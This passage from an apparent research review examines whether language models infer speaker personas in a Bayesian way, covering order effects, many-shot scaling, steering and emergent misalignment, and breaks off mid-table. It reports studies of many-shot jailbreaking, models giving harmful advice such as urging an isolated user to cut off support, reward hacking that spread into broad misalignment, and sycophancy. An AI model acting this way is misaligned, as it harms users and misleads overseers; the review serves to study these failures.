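Bayes' rule gives the same answer whether evidence arrives in one batch or several. In the physician example, two messages with the clinical term multiply the odds by 36 whether the reader updates after each message or once after both.

Laddha and colleagues found that splitting the same text into separate messages can change which part a model follows. When two conflicting lines shared a message, models followed the first 72 to 95% of the time, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before answering. When each line had its own message, they followed the first only 23 to 63% of the time. Some of this change is sensible, since a new message is a natural place to revise an instruction. That doesn't explain why models follow the first line so consistently within a single message.

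In a real conversation, the assistant also replies between pieces of evidence. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) finds that models become less reliable when users reveal a task over several turns, and that starting again with the same information can work much better than continuing. It recommends asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then starting a new conversation with the result.

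The restarted conversation has the user's information but not the assistant's earlier replies. A Bayesian reader would learn nothing about the user from those replies that it couldn't learn from the user's messages, so removing them shouldn't change the posterior. If it does, the model may be treating its own guesses as evidence, or failing to find the user's statements among its replies. These experiments measure how well models complete tasks, and comparable evidence on how they infer who the user is seems to be lacking.

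*CAPE* (2025) tests persona more directly. It gives models a personality questionnaire, varying the order of the questions and leaving earlier answers in the context. The profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo stayed stable, while those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted considerably, most of all when questions about the same trait were grouped together. Because the models' earlier answers become part of the evidence, reordering the questions can change the evidence as well as its order.

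### What averaging can repair

Averaging works well when a positional bias is the same for every option. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses it when a model playing a persona chooses between two options. The paper measures the gap between the model's scores for the second and first options, then swaps the options and measures again. If the model prefers one option by *d* and adds a bonus *b* to whichever comes second, the two gaps are *d* + *b* and −*d* + *b*. Taking half the difference between them cancels the bonus and leaves *d*.

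Order effects are harder to correct when the evidence is about a persona. The recency reader in the first table gives 0.24 in one order and 0.94 in the other. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.59 and averaging the log odds gives 0.69, but the correct answer is 0.83. Averaging removes the dependence on order, but half the messages in every run still count for half their proper weight.

Training can reduce order effects. Chen and colleagues added a training penalty for changing predictions when the order of a profile changed. GPT-2's worst-case score rose from 11.9 to 14.3 and its best-case score fell from 16.8 to 15.0, but BART's gap between best and worst remained above 20 points.

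A developer can average over orders of a written profile, because its facts have no natural sequence. With 31 attributes there are about 8 × 10³³ orders, so a developer can only sample them, and each sampled order requires another run of the model for every word. The order of turns in a live conversation carries meaning, so a developer can't shuffle them or use the method of restarting position numbers that Chlon and colleagues tried on independent examples. Averaging also can't undo earlier replies. If a model overlooks an early sign that the user is a physician and writes ten replies for a layperson, those replies stay in the context, and the user's later messages respond to them.

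## Does persona behaviour grow with examples as Bayes' rule predicts?

Bayes' rule predicts how fast a persona's probability should rise as examples of its behaviour, called shots, accumulate in the context. If the shots are equally informative, and independent given the speaker, each one adds the same amount to the persona's log odds, so its probability follows an S-curve.

Suppose only one writer in 1,000 is a physician, and every message contains the clinical term. With the same rates as before, the posterior probability that the writer is a physician rises from 0.001 to 0.006, 0.03, 0.18, 0.56, 0.89 and 0.98 over six messages. It changes little over the first two messages and then seems to jump, although every message multiplies the odds by six.

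### S-curves and power laws

An S-shaped curve alone is weak evidence for Bayes' rule, since almost any probability that rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 traces one. The end of the curve is more informative. If each example adds the same amount to the log odds, then once the persona is likely, each example also cuts the probability of the alternative by about the same factor.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) reported a slower rise in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, where they found that a long series of examples can weaken a model's safeguards. They fitted a power law in which the negative log-probability of the behaviour after $n$ shots falls towards a floor in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$. If the floor is zero, going from 64 to 128 shots reduces the negative log-probability by the same factor as going from 32 to 64. The log odds of the behaviour then eventually grow with the logarithm of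 the number of shots.

The next table compares three ways the log odds could grow. All three readers start at −4 and reach even odds after 16 shots. For simplicity, the persona always shows the behaviour and the alternative never does, so the probability of the behaviour equals the probability of the persona.

| Shots | Log odds grow with *N* | With √*N* | With log(1 + *N*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
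| 4 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.99999 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 128 | above 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.95 |

Only the reader in the first column adds the same amount for every shot. All three curves would be S-shaped on a graph with a logarithmic axis for the number of shots, which researchers often use for such results.

### A scaling law with a prior in it

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived the curve that an ideal Bayesian learner would follow and fitted it to real models. With two candidate sources for the examples, the probability of the behaviour after $n$ shots is

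$$p(n) = \frac{\rho_+ P_+^{Kn+1} + \rho_- P_-^{Kn+1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{Kn} + \rho_- P_-^{Kn}}$$

$\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ are the priors of the persona and the alternative, and $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities that each would produce one of the examples. Each example multiplies a source's weight by the source's probability of producing it, and the extra factor in the numerator is the probability of producing the next one. With $K = 1$ and the priors and rates from the original physician example, the formula gives the same predictions for the clinical term as before.

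Arora and colleagues added the learning efficiency $K$ to Bayes' rule because an example can contain many tokens, and some examples are more informative than others. But $K$ changes only how far each example moves the weights on the sources, not how the sources predict the next example. A model with $K = 0.5$ is therefore like the reader described earlier, moving half as far in log odds as Bayes' rule requires given its own likelihoods.

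They compared this law with the power law, a bounded power law that levels off at both ends, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of the number of shots. They first tested small networks on artificial data with five hidden sources, of the kind Xie and colleagues designed. They then tested seven post-trained Gemma and Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters on tasks that included yes-no questionnaires for three personas. The table gives the typical error as a fraction of the average probability. The last column averages their results for the 21 combinations of model and persona.

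| Curve | Artificial data, fitted to all shots | Artificial data, predicted from the first 5% | Personas, fitted to all shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.050 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.050 |

The Bayesian law's clearest success is predicting the rest of a curve from the first 5% of shots. But when the fit used the first 10%, 20% or 50%, the power law had a slightly lower average error. The Bayesian law also did well only in a simplified version, which gives each source a single probability for all examples from other sources. Without that simplification, its error in the 5% test was 0.182, the highest of all.

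The law's fitted parameters made sense on the artificial data. The priors were roughly equal, as the true ones were, and $K$ rose when each example was longer and so more informative. But on the personas, the Bayesian law had the lowest error in only one of the 21 cases. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning, but do not claim to have proved it, because other curves fit equally well.

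The fitted efficiencies ($K$) for personas are also very low. For the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, $K$ was 0.067 for Machiavellianism, 0.026 for narcissism and 0.064 for psychopathy. Taken literally, these values mean that the model needed 15 to 39 shots to move as far as Bayes' rule predicts for one shot. The base version, with values between 0.11 and 0.16, needed six to nine.

These figures may exaggerate the under-updating, because a lower $P_-$ can partly offset a lower $K$. The speed of learning depends on $K \log(P_+/P_-)$. If $P_+$ is close to 1, lowering $P_-$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 changes the predictions by at most 0.01, but halves the $K$ that gives the same speed. Measuring $P_-$ independently would resolve this ambiguity, for instance by using a context that identifies the speaker as someone without the trait.

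### Shots and steering in one equation

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on personas, varying the number of examples in the model's prompt and steering its internal activations. They tested five personas, which were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half the questions and "No" to the other half, so a model could not match the persona by always giving the same answer.

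Each context contained 0 to 128 questions with the persona's answers, laid out as a conversation, followed by a new question. The researchers recorded the probability of the persona's answer and averaged it over 100 random selections of examples. They tested post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

They used steering vectors to change the network from inside. A steering vector is a direction in the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. They took the average activations for answers that matched the persona and subtracted the average for answers that didn't. They then added a multiple $m$ of this difference to the activations at one layer while the model answered. A negative $m$ pushes the model away from the persona.

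Their equation for the log odds of the persona after $N$ shots is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{not persona})} = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here, $b$ is the log odds with no shots and no steering, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering, and $\gamma$ is the contribution of the first shot. The discount $\alpha$ makes later shots count for less. If $\alpha$ is 0, every shot adds the same amount, as in the simple Bayesian prediction. If $\gamma$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the first shot adds 1 to the log odds, the sixteenth adds 0.13 and the hundredth 0.05.

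Setting the log odds to zero gives the crossover point, the number of shots at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and no steering, the crossover is at 4² = 16 shots. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds moves it to 3² = 9 shots, and steering that subtracts 1 moves it to 5² = 25. A small amount of steering can therefore greatly change the number of examples needed to reach the crossover. Without the discount, the three crossovers would be at 4, 3 and 5 shots.

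The equation described the averages well. The correlation between its predictions and the models' probabilities in held-out conditions was 0.98 for Llama, 0.98 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For the crossover points, the correlations were 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97. The correlation was also 0.98 for Llama 3.1 70B, which took on the personas after a few examples. It was 0.87 for another set of traits that the models already expressed readily, such as an interest in science.

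### Is steering a change of prior?

Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the model's prior for a persona. They assume that the network represents the persona along one direction in its activations, and that the persona's log odds rise in proportion to how far the activations lie in that direction. Adding $m$ units along this direction then shifts the log odds by a constant $am$ whatever the context contains, just as a change of prior would.

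Steering could act as extra evidence instead of a change of prior, since both add to the log odds. The discount could help separate the two explanations. If steering acted as extra shots, and the discount applied to those too, steering equivalent to seven shots would always lower the crossover by seven. If steering changed the prior, the same amount that lowered the crossover by nine shots, from 25 to 16, would lower it by only seven from 16, to 9. Bigelow and colleagues don't report comparing the two explanations.

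The interpretation also holds only for moderate steering. On Llama 3.1 8B, the persona's probability rose steadily as steering strength increased from −3 to 3 for the first three personas, and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger steering, the chance of an answer matching the persona moved towards 50%, even after many shots, whereas a very strong prior would fix the answers at one extreme. Steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini, so the method does not change a persona's prior in every model.

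### What the correlation of 0.98 tests

Each fit had four adjustable numbers and 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 shot counts and 29 steering strengths. Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation by holding out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicting their results from the rest. The equation was therefore always fitted to the full range from 0 to 128 shots, usually at strengths only slightly above and below the missing ones. This tests whether the effect of steering changes smoothly and adds to the effect of the shots. It is a much weaker test of whether $N^{1-\alpha}$ is the right form of growth. Testing that properly would require fitting the equation to, say, the first 16 shots and predicting the result at 128.

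High correlations are also easy to obtain when many of the values lie near 0 or 1, because an equation that puts the rise from near 0 to near 1 in about the right place gets most of those values right. Bigelow and colleagues gave the long stretches near 1 less weight in the fitting, but they report no fits of other curves to the same data.

Averaging across questions could create an apparent discount that no single conversation has. Suppose that each shot adds 1 to the log odds of the persona's answer for half the questions, and 0.1 for the other half, with both halves starting at −4. The average probability rises from 0.02 to 0.26 after 4 shots, 0.54 after 16 and 0.75 after 40. If we convert these averages back to log odds, the first 4 shots add 3.0, the next 12 add 1.2 and the next 24 add 0.9. A researcher who fitted only the averages would find strong discounting, although neither half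 has any.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives a general version of this effect. A learner's error falls exponentially if it meets every kind of situation equally often, but can fall as a power law if some situations are much rarer than others. *EdgeBench* (2026) averaged the progress of AI agents over 134 tasks and found very regular S-curves in the logarithm of time, though the regularity was sharp only across many tasks, not within one. Those tasks had nothing to do with inferring a speaker, so a clean S-curve in averaged data is not a sign of persona inference.

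Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their equation fits averages better than individual results. They compare this with findings that people's judgments can be optimal in aggregate even when individual ones are not. But a good fit to averages doesn't show that the model is Bayesian within a single conversation, just as it doesn't for averages over different orders.

The discount itself does not come from Bayes' rule. Bigelow and colleagues begin with a persona whose log-likelihood falls by a fixed amount for every answer that doesn't match it, which gives equal additions for each shot. They then borrow a correction from Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, who used it to describe how small networks learn during training. The correction assumes that the loss on the $n$-th example, above some floor, is $A/n^{\alpha}$. Adding up that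 loss over $N$ examples gives

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

and this sum replaces the $N$ equal contributions that a Bayesian learner would count.

The finished equation conflicts with the power law assumed in deriving it. With $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the equation gives a loss on the persona's answer of 0.69 at 16 shots and 0.018 at 64, about 38 times lower, whereas the power law would only halve the loss. The discount is therefore better treated as a description of the data than as a consequence of the theory.

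### Do redundant examples deserve a discount?

A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that Bayes' rule doesn't predict equal additions from each example here, because the questions for each persona all concern the same trait. Someone who has agreed with one statement about manipulating people will probably agree with the next, so the second answer adds less information than the first.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard result for measurements with normally distributed errors. If each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, then $k$ reports are worth

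$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 10 reports are worth 5.3 and 100 are worth 9.2, and no number of reports can be worth more than 10. So a discount is compatible with Bayes' rule, but this one has a ceiling, while $N^{1-\alpha}$ grows without limit.

The curve is different if we are uncertain about the alternative speaker. Suppose the persona always gives the matching answer, while any other speaker does so at its own unknown rate, with every rate equally likely. The chance that another speaker gives $n$ matching answers in a row is $1/(n+1)$, so the log odds of the persona rise by $\log(n+1)$. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026), which concerns how people learn a language, derives the general rule that repeated evidence grows in proportion to $n$ if the rate is known, and to $\log n$ if the rate is unknown but constant.

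In this second case, the behaviour can become very likely before the persona does. After nine matching answers, a reader certain that the speaker was not the persona would still give a tenth a probability of 10/11 (0.91). Bigelow and colleagues treat the probability of the matching answer as the probability of the persona, which would be wrong for such a reader.

Small networks can learn either kind of inference. Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks to predict balls drawn from urns with different mixtures of colours. When the training data contained few urns, the networks inferred which of those urns the balls came from. When it contained many, they estimated the mixture from the draws, as a reader might estimate a speaker's personal rate. Both strategies are Bayesian but use different priors, and they predict different growth in persona behaviour as the number of shots increases.

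The discount could also come from imperfect memory. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) fits a model in which older evidence can lose weight, as Gupta and colleagues found with coin flips. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which studies belief updating in people's interactions with AI, raises the number of observations to a power, as Bigelow and colleagues do. It treats a power of 1 as the Bayesian benchmark and a lower power as a distortion of it.

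To show that a discount is rational, an experimenter would have to measure how redundant the examples are and check that the discount matches that redundancy. Shao and colleagues did this with abstract reports instead of personas. In their problems, two sources each gave three reports about a hidden fact, and each report was correct 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as 3 independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.70 if the correlation between errors is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and 1 if the reports are copies.

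The researchers asked models for probabilities with and without an instruction to count each source once. When the reports were independent, the instruction increased the average squared error of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by 0.044. Counting each source once causes almost exactly that much error, so both models must have been very close to the correct answer without the instruction. When the reports were copies, the instruction reduced the average squared error of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, by 0.030, so its error without the instruction was at least 0.030.

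The strongest models therefore don't discount independent evidence automatically, at least when they can treat the problem as a calculation. The prompts stated how reliable the reports were and how they depended on one another, information that conversations don't include. The equivalent test for personas would compare 50 near-identical statements with 50 that cover different situations. A Bayesian reader should discount the near-identical statements much more heavily.

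### Could the models be copying a pattern?

Another possibility is that the models learn a rule for answering without inferring any character. A post-trained assistant would be unlikely to give most of the persona's answers, so a model could match them by learning to give the opposite of its usual answer. This rule would work whether the persona's answer was "Yes" or "No".

Bigelow and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to testing this, though it didn't involve a persona. They gave a model sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" systematically switched, so it had to learn a new meaning for each label. The model needed many more examples than it did for the personas, but the same equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results.

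This is good evidence that the equation applies to more than personas, which also makes it weak evidence for persona inference. If we said the model infers a hidden "labeller" who switches the labels, any rule a model can learn would count as a character. The difference in speed is more interesting, because a model that has seen many cynical characters in training, but few people who switch labels, should need fewer examples to recognise the cynic. But the two tasks differ in the number of possible answers and the difficulty of the questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior.

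Models could also be copying more literally. Transformers can look back through the context for something similar to the current question and reuse the answer that followed it. With more examples, a close match becomes more likely, so the copied answer improves. Anil and colleagues showed with simplified calculations that this kind of mechanism could produce a power law. Arora and colleagues object that real curves level off at both ends, unlike a plain power law, so the simplified mechanism must be incomplete. But a more elaborate form of copying might also produce curves that level off, and the bounded power law fits the persona data slightly better than the Bayesian law.

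Examples can help in an even simpler way, by showing the model the format and topic. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) cites earlier findings that smaller models often benefit mainly from these, while larger ones make more use of which answer goes with which question. Reversing the answers in the context would control for format and topic, because it reverses the evidence about the speaker but leaves both of them unchanged.

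Literal copying should work well only for questions that closely resemble an example. A model that had inferred a cynical speaker should also answer unfamiliar questions cynically, and might change its answers about traits that none of the examples mention.

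## Does evidence about one trait change the others?

If one hidden character produces many traits, evidence about one trait must change the predictions for the others. The size of the change depends on how strongly the traits go together in the training text. A model that just copies its examples changes only the behaviour they show.

### One latent variable and two traits

Suppose half of all physicians and one in twenty laypeople work nights, and that night work doesn't affect how often either group uses the clinical term. With the usual prior of 0.2 that the writer is a physician, the reader gives night work a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. One message with the term raises the probability that the writer is a physician to 0.6, which raises the probability of night work to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32, even though nobody has mentioned night work.

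| Messages so far, all with the term | Posterior for physician | Bayesian reader's probability of night work | Copier's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

With only two personas, $z_1$ and $z_2$, observing trait $A$ changes the forecast for trait $B$ by

$$P(B \mid A) - P(B) = \big[P(z_1 \mid A) - P(z_1)\big]\,\big[P(B \mid z_1) - P(B \mid z_2)\big]$$

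Here, that is 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18. If physicians and laypeople were equally likely to own a dog, the clinical term would not change the forecast for dog ownership, however often it appeared.

The effect must also work in reverse. Learning that the writer works nights raises the predicted probability of the term from 0.20 to 0.46. This is an increase by a factor of 2.29, the same factor by which the term raises the probability of night work.

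A network could pass both tests by learning that clinical vocabulary and night work occur in the same texts, without representing physicians. An experimenter can check for this by stating in the text that the writer is a physician, then adding more clinical terms. The probability of night work should stay at 0.5, but a network that relied on the direct association would keep raising it.

### Narrow examples, unrelated answers

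In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of an assistant giving reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions. A second model scored the answers, and the researchers counted coherent answers with very low alignment scores as misaligned. As a control, they gave Gemini the same advice as excerpts from documents to consult.

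The examples produced misaligned answers more often than the documents did, by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. This was true for all ten sets of examples in each subject. Some of the questions were close to the subject of the examples, so the researchers also analysed 35 that had nothing to do with money, physical risk, medicine or crime. On these, the finance examples produced misaligned answers 28.6% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the documents. When one user described feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off their existing social support.

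The documents put the same harmful words in the context, so word association cannot explain the difference. A Bayesian reader would expect this difference, because giving reckless advice is much stronger evidence about a speaker's character than consulting a document that contains it. Sound advice of matching length and subject produced no misaligned answers in any condition.

However, the model could have learned a general rule, such as "recommend the reckless option", and applied it everywhere. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would also predict their results. Recklessness about money and about friendship may be one trait in two settings, so this is a weaker test than the one with clinical terms and night work.

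The effect was smaller in Grok 4.1, at 10.9 points for finance, and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. A strong prior for the assistant persona could explain why those three models showed no effect. But in Gemini the finance effect was largest with two to eight examples and weakened with more, as the model refused more often. More evidence for a reckless adviser should not make that adviser less likely, so a Bayesian account would need another hypothesis that the extra examples make more likely, such as that someone is testing the assistant.

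### Clues that add up to a person

Biographical clues give a better test, because a person's birthplace and their view of physics are clearly different traits. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 questions about an unnamed person's life, with first-person answers. The 15 personas were ten historical figures and five typical people of particular eras. The researchers then asked for the speaker's name, birthplace, era, occupation and most important person, along with open questions such as what the speaker would do as ruler of the world. The model adopted the identity more often when it had more clues.

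Another test used claims that are false today. The person would have believed some of them, such as that light travels through an invisible ether, and rejected others on the same topics. The two groups received different scores from a classifier that uses the model's activations to detect whether the model represents a statement as true. With 32 clues, the gap was about half as large as the gap from a full description of the character. Neither neutral facts nor facts shuffled between different people produced this effect. The shuffled facts are an especially useful control because they are still biographical, but no single person fits them all.

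So the clues led to something that none of them stated. But the scores for the false claims stayed close to "false", which suggests that the clues changed the model's prediction of what the person would say more than its own view of physics.

### Do the other traits move by the right amount?

Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Demographics*, compared models with survey data on how people's opinions go together. In the 2018 survey, 564 Americans rated 64 controversial statements, which fell into nine groups of related opinions. They gave each model a respondent's demographic details and one of the respondent's opinions, then compared its answers on other statements with the respondent's. The table gives the average error on a scale from −3 to 3.

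| Model | Demographics only | With an opinion from another group | With an opinion from the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.70 | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 2.16 | 1.60 |

An opinion improved the answers only when it came from the same group. These models are now old, but the control is good because any effect of simply adding an opinion would appear in both of the last two columns.

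The results for individual groups of statements are less encouraging, because most of these models improved least on the political statements, where similarity of subject could help little. Statements about ghosts share a subject, whereas polarising political statements are linked mainly by the kind of person who agrees with them. Without demographic details, giving GPT-4o mini one opinion about the supernatural reduced its error on the other ghost statements from 1.49 to 1.05, but giving it one political opinion reduced its error on the other political statements only from 1.19 to 1.18. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved slightly on the political statements, Mistral got worse, and only Llama improved substantially.

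More recent models seem to make the opposite mistake and let a profile determine too much. *Answering the persona, not the person* built 14,000 simulated respondents from the details of real Europeans and compared their answers to 15 questions with the real people's answers. Differences between profiles produced variation equal to 62% of the total variation in human answers for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini, compared with 19% for the people. The models' answers varied along about five effective dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the people's. Rerunning the same prompt produced only 12% as much variation as the profile leaves unexplained in people.

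A Bayesian reader who knows someone's profile should still be unsure of their answers, and samples from its predictive distribution should show that uncertainty. One defence of the Bayesian account is that traits are more tightly linked in the training text than in life, because people who write about a devout rural voter tend to mention what is typical of one. This is plausible, but it means the account has to be tested against associations in the text rather than against surveys. The problem also appears outside surveys of the general public. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work by Shi and Haupt in which simulated philosophers' answers were too strongly correlated across questions.

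In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven pairs of base and post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They changed one of 57 attributes at a time, such as the speaker's tolerance for risk, and measured the change in the log odds between two answers. They fitted patterns in these changes using 181 questions about opinions, decisions and social judgments, then tested the patterns on 45 new questions.

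Each attribute had fairly regular effects across questions, but these did not carry over well to new settings. One model's effects typically accounted for only about 47% of the squared size of another's. In six post-trained models, rewording the prompt changed the pattern enough that refitting it gave better predictions than reusing the old fit, although rewording should not change which traits go together in people. On a separate set of survey questions, the models got the direction of differences between human groups right only 57 to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two random halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95% of the time.

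Zhou and colleagues also found that, in the base models, a trait had only 2 to 10% as much effect in a full profile as it had alone. Bayes' rule can produce a similar loss. In the night-work example, the first clinical term raises the log odds of night work by 1.06, but the fourth raises them by only 0.03, because the reader is already almost certain that the writer is a physician. This explanation works only if the rest of the profile has already settled what the added trait would indicate. An experimenter could check by adding a trait that the profile leaves open. The length of the prompt or the position of the added trait might also explain the result, and the experiment does not separate these possibilities.

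### Training on a narrow fault

The best-known cross-trait effect is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of bad behaviour, such as unsafe code or bad medical advice, also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B in this way and took a Qwen 2.5 14B model from earlier work by Turner and colleagues. They asked each model 24 open questions, 50 times per question. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 12.6% in Qwen 2.5, 10% in Qwen 3 and 6% in Llama 3.3.

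Marks and colleagues explain the spread by treating the training data as evidence about the assistant's character, since someone who gives harmful medical advice is more likely to be malicious in general. A simple version of this explanation is hard to reconcile with how often models misbehave on different tasks. Suppose a trained model gives bad medical advice 90% of the time but misaligned answers to open questions only 10% of the time. A mixture of a decent persona and a thoroughly malicious one cannot produce both rates with the same weights. Adding a third persona that gives dangerous medical advice but is otherwise ordinary would explain both rates. But if we add a specialized persona for every training set, the explanation no longer predicts that any trait will spread.

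Some evidence suggests that training a model on a character affects its other traits more than training it on errors does. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, by Su and colleagues, compared training data written in character with data that was merely wrong. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the in-character data produced stronger misalignment that transferred more widely, without reducing the model's capabilities. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories about contrasting characters and found that the assistant took on the behaviour of whichever character it resembled more.

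In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the association. They identified internal features that controlled the misbehaviour in four models, then searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for text connected with those features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the models learned the association from fiction, but it doesn't show that the misbehaviour spreads in proportion to the strength of the association in the text.

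### When there is a harmless reason

The misbehaviour spreads much less if the training prompts give a harmless reason for the fault, such as by asking for insecure code. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. Its effect resembles what statisticians call explaining away, in which evidence for one cause of an event makes another cause less likely. For example, a wet pavement suggests rain, but much less strongly if you can see a sprinkler.

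Suppose 2% of programmers are malicious. When nobody asks for a vulnerability, a malicious programmer inserts one 50% of the time and a decent programmer 1% of the time. One vulnerability then raises the probability that the programmer is malicious from 0.02 to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0098) = 0.51. If the client asked for the vulnerability, and both kinds of programmer comply with such requests 90% of the time, the probability stays at 0.02.

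Several results fit this explanation. Tan and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that prompts worked only when their meaning suited the behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training tasks were scored and had become more broadly misaligned. The broader misalignment disappeared when they also trained the model on documents that broke the conceptual link between such exploits and bad behaviour.

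Some explanations do not assume that the model infers a character. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by Wichers and colleagues, which shares its title with a separate paper, considers only how strongly a trait appears in each context and how much a change learned in one context transfers to another. If the prompt already makes the model misbehave, training changes its behavior little, so there is little to transfer. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts worked better when they elicited the unwanted behavior more strongly, as this explanation predicts. But the finding does not rule out explaining away, because a request that gives a decent programmer a reason to comply should also elicit more insecure code.

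If a prompt excuses the fault without producing it, explaining away predicts that the prompt will still protect the model, while the other explanation predicts little protection. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts in emergent-misalignment experiments often fail to elicit the fault before training, perhaps because the models refuse. These experiments could therefore help test which explanation is right.

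A third possibility is that the model learns to misbehave only when the prompt resembles the training prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites evidence from Riché and Warncke that fixed training prompts can make both wanted and unwanted traits depend on features of the prompt. In that case the model has learned the unwanted trait, but normal use doesn't trigger it. Tan and colleagues also found that inoculating a model against writing in Spanish changed how strongly it learned to write in capital letters, which is hard to explain by inference about character.

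### Why a change of weights is not an in-context update

One prior and one set of likelihoods might explain all of a model's predictions within a conversation, but training can change both, and even which personas the model can represent. Training also counts repeated evidence more than once. Sturgeon and colleagues, for example, trained some of their historical personas on the same 300 examples three times. Each pass changes the weights, although a Bayesian reader would learn nothing new from a second copy of the same examples.

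*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a small amount of harmless training data, even on unrelated subjects, can reverse the misalignment. Under Bayes' rule, a few examples can outweigh many only if each is much stronger evidence. It seems simpler to suppose that the latest training has a large effect because it is recent.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide the clearest evidence that the two processes differ. They trained five models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and OLMo, to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and measured how often the models did so in others. They converted each rate to a probit, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. When training could change the whole network, the probits for any two subjects lay close to one straight line across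 models and training settings. For medical advice and do-it-yourself advice, the line explained 97% of the variation.

A line shared by the models suggests that they learned similar associations. But training only three layers of the network spread the unsafe behaviour further when those layers were near the input. Between the same two subjects, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The training examples were the same, and Bayes' rule has no term for which layers are trained on them. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

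If a model mixed two fixed personas and only the weight on the bad one changed, the two rates would lie on a straight line when plotted as percentages. The rates for unsafe advice don't quite fit this prediction, because they follow a straight line in probits, which is a curve in percentages. For sycophancy, the rates in different subjects were nearly equal, so a straight line fits on either scale.

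### Traits that fail to move together

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six kinds of bad behaviour. They asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, and counted its response to a question as harmful if any of the ten answers was harmful. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled.

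| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
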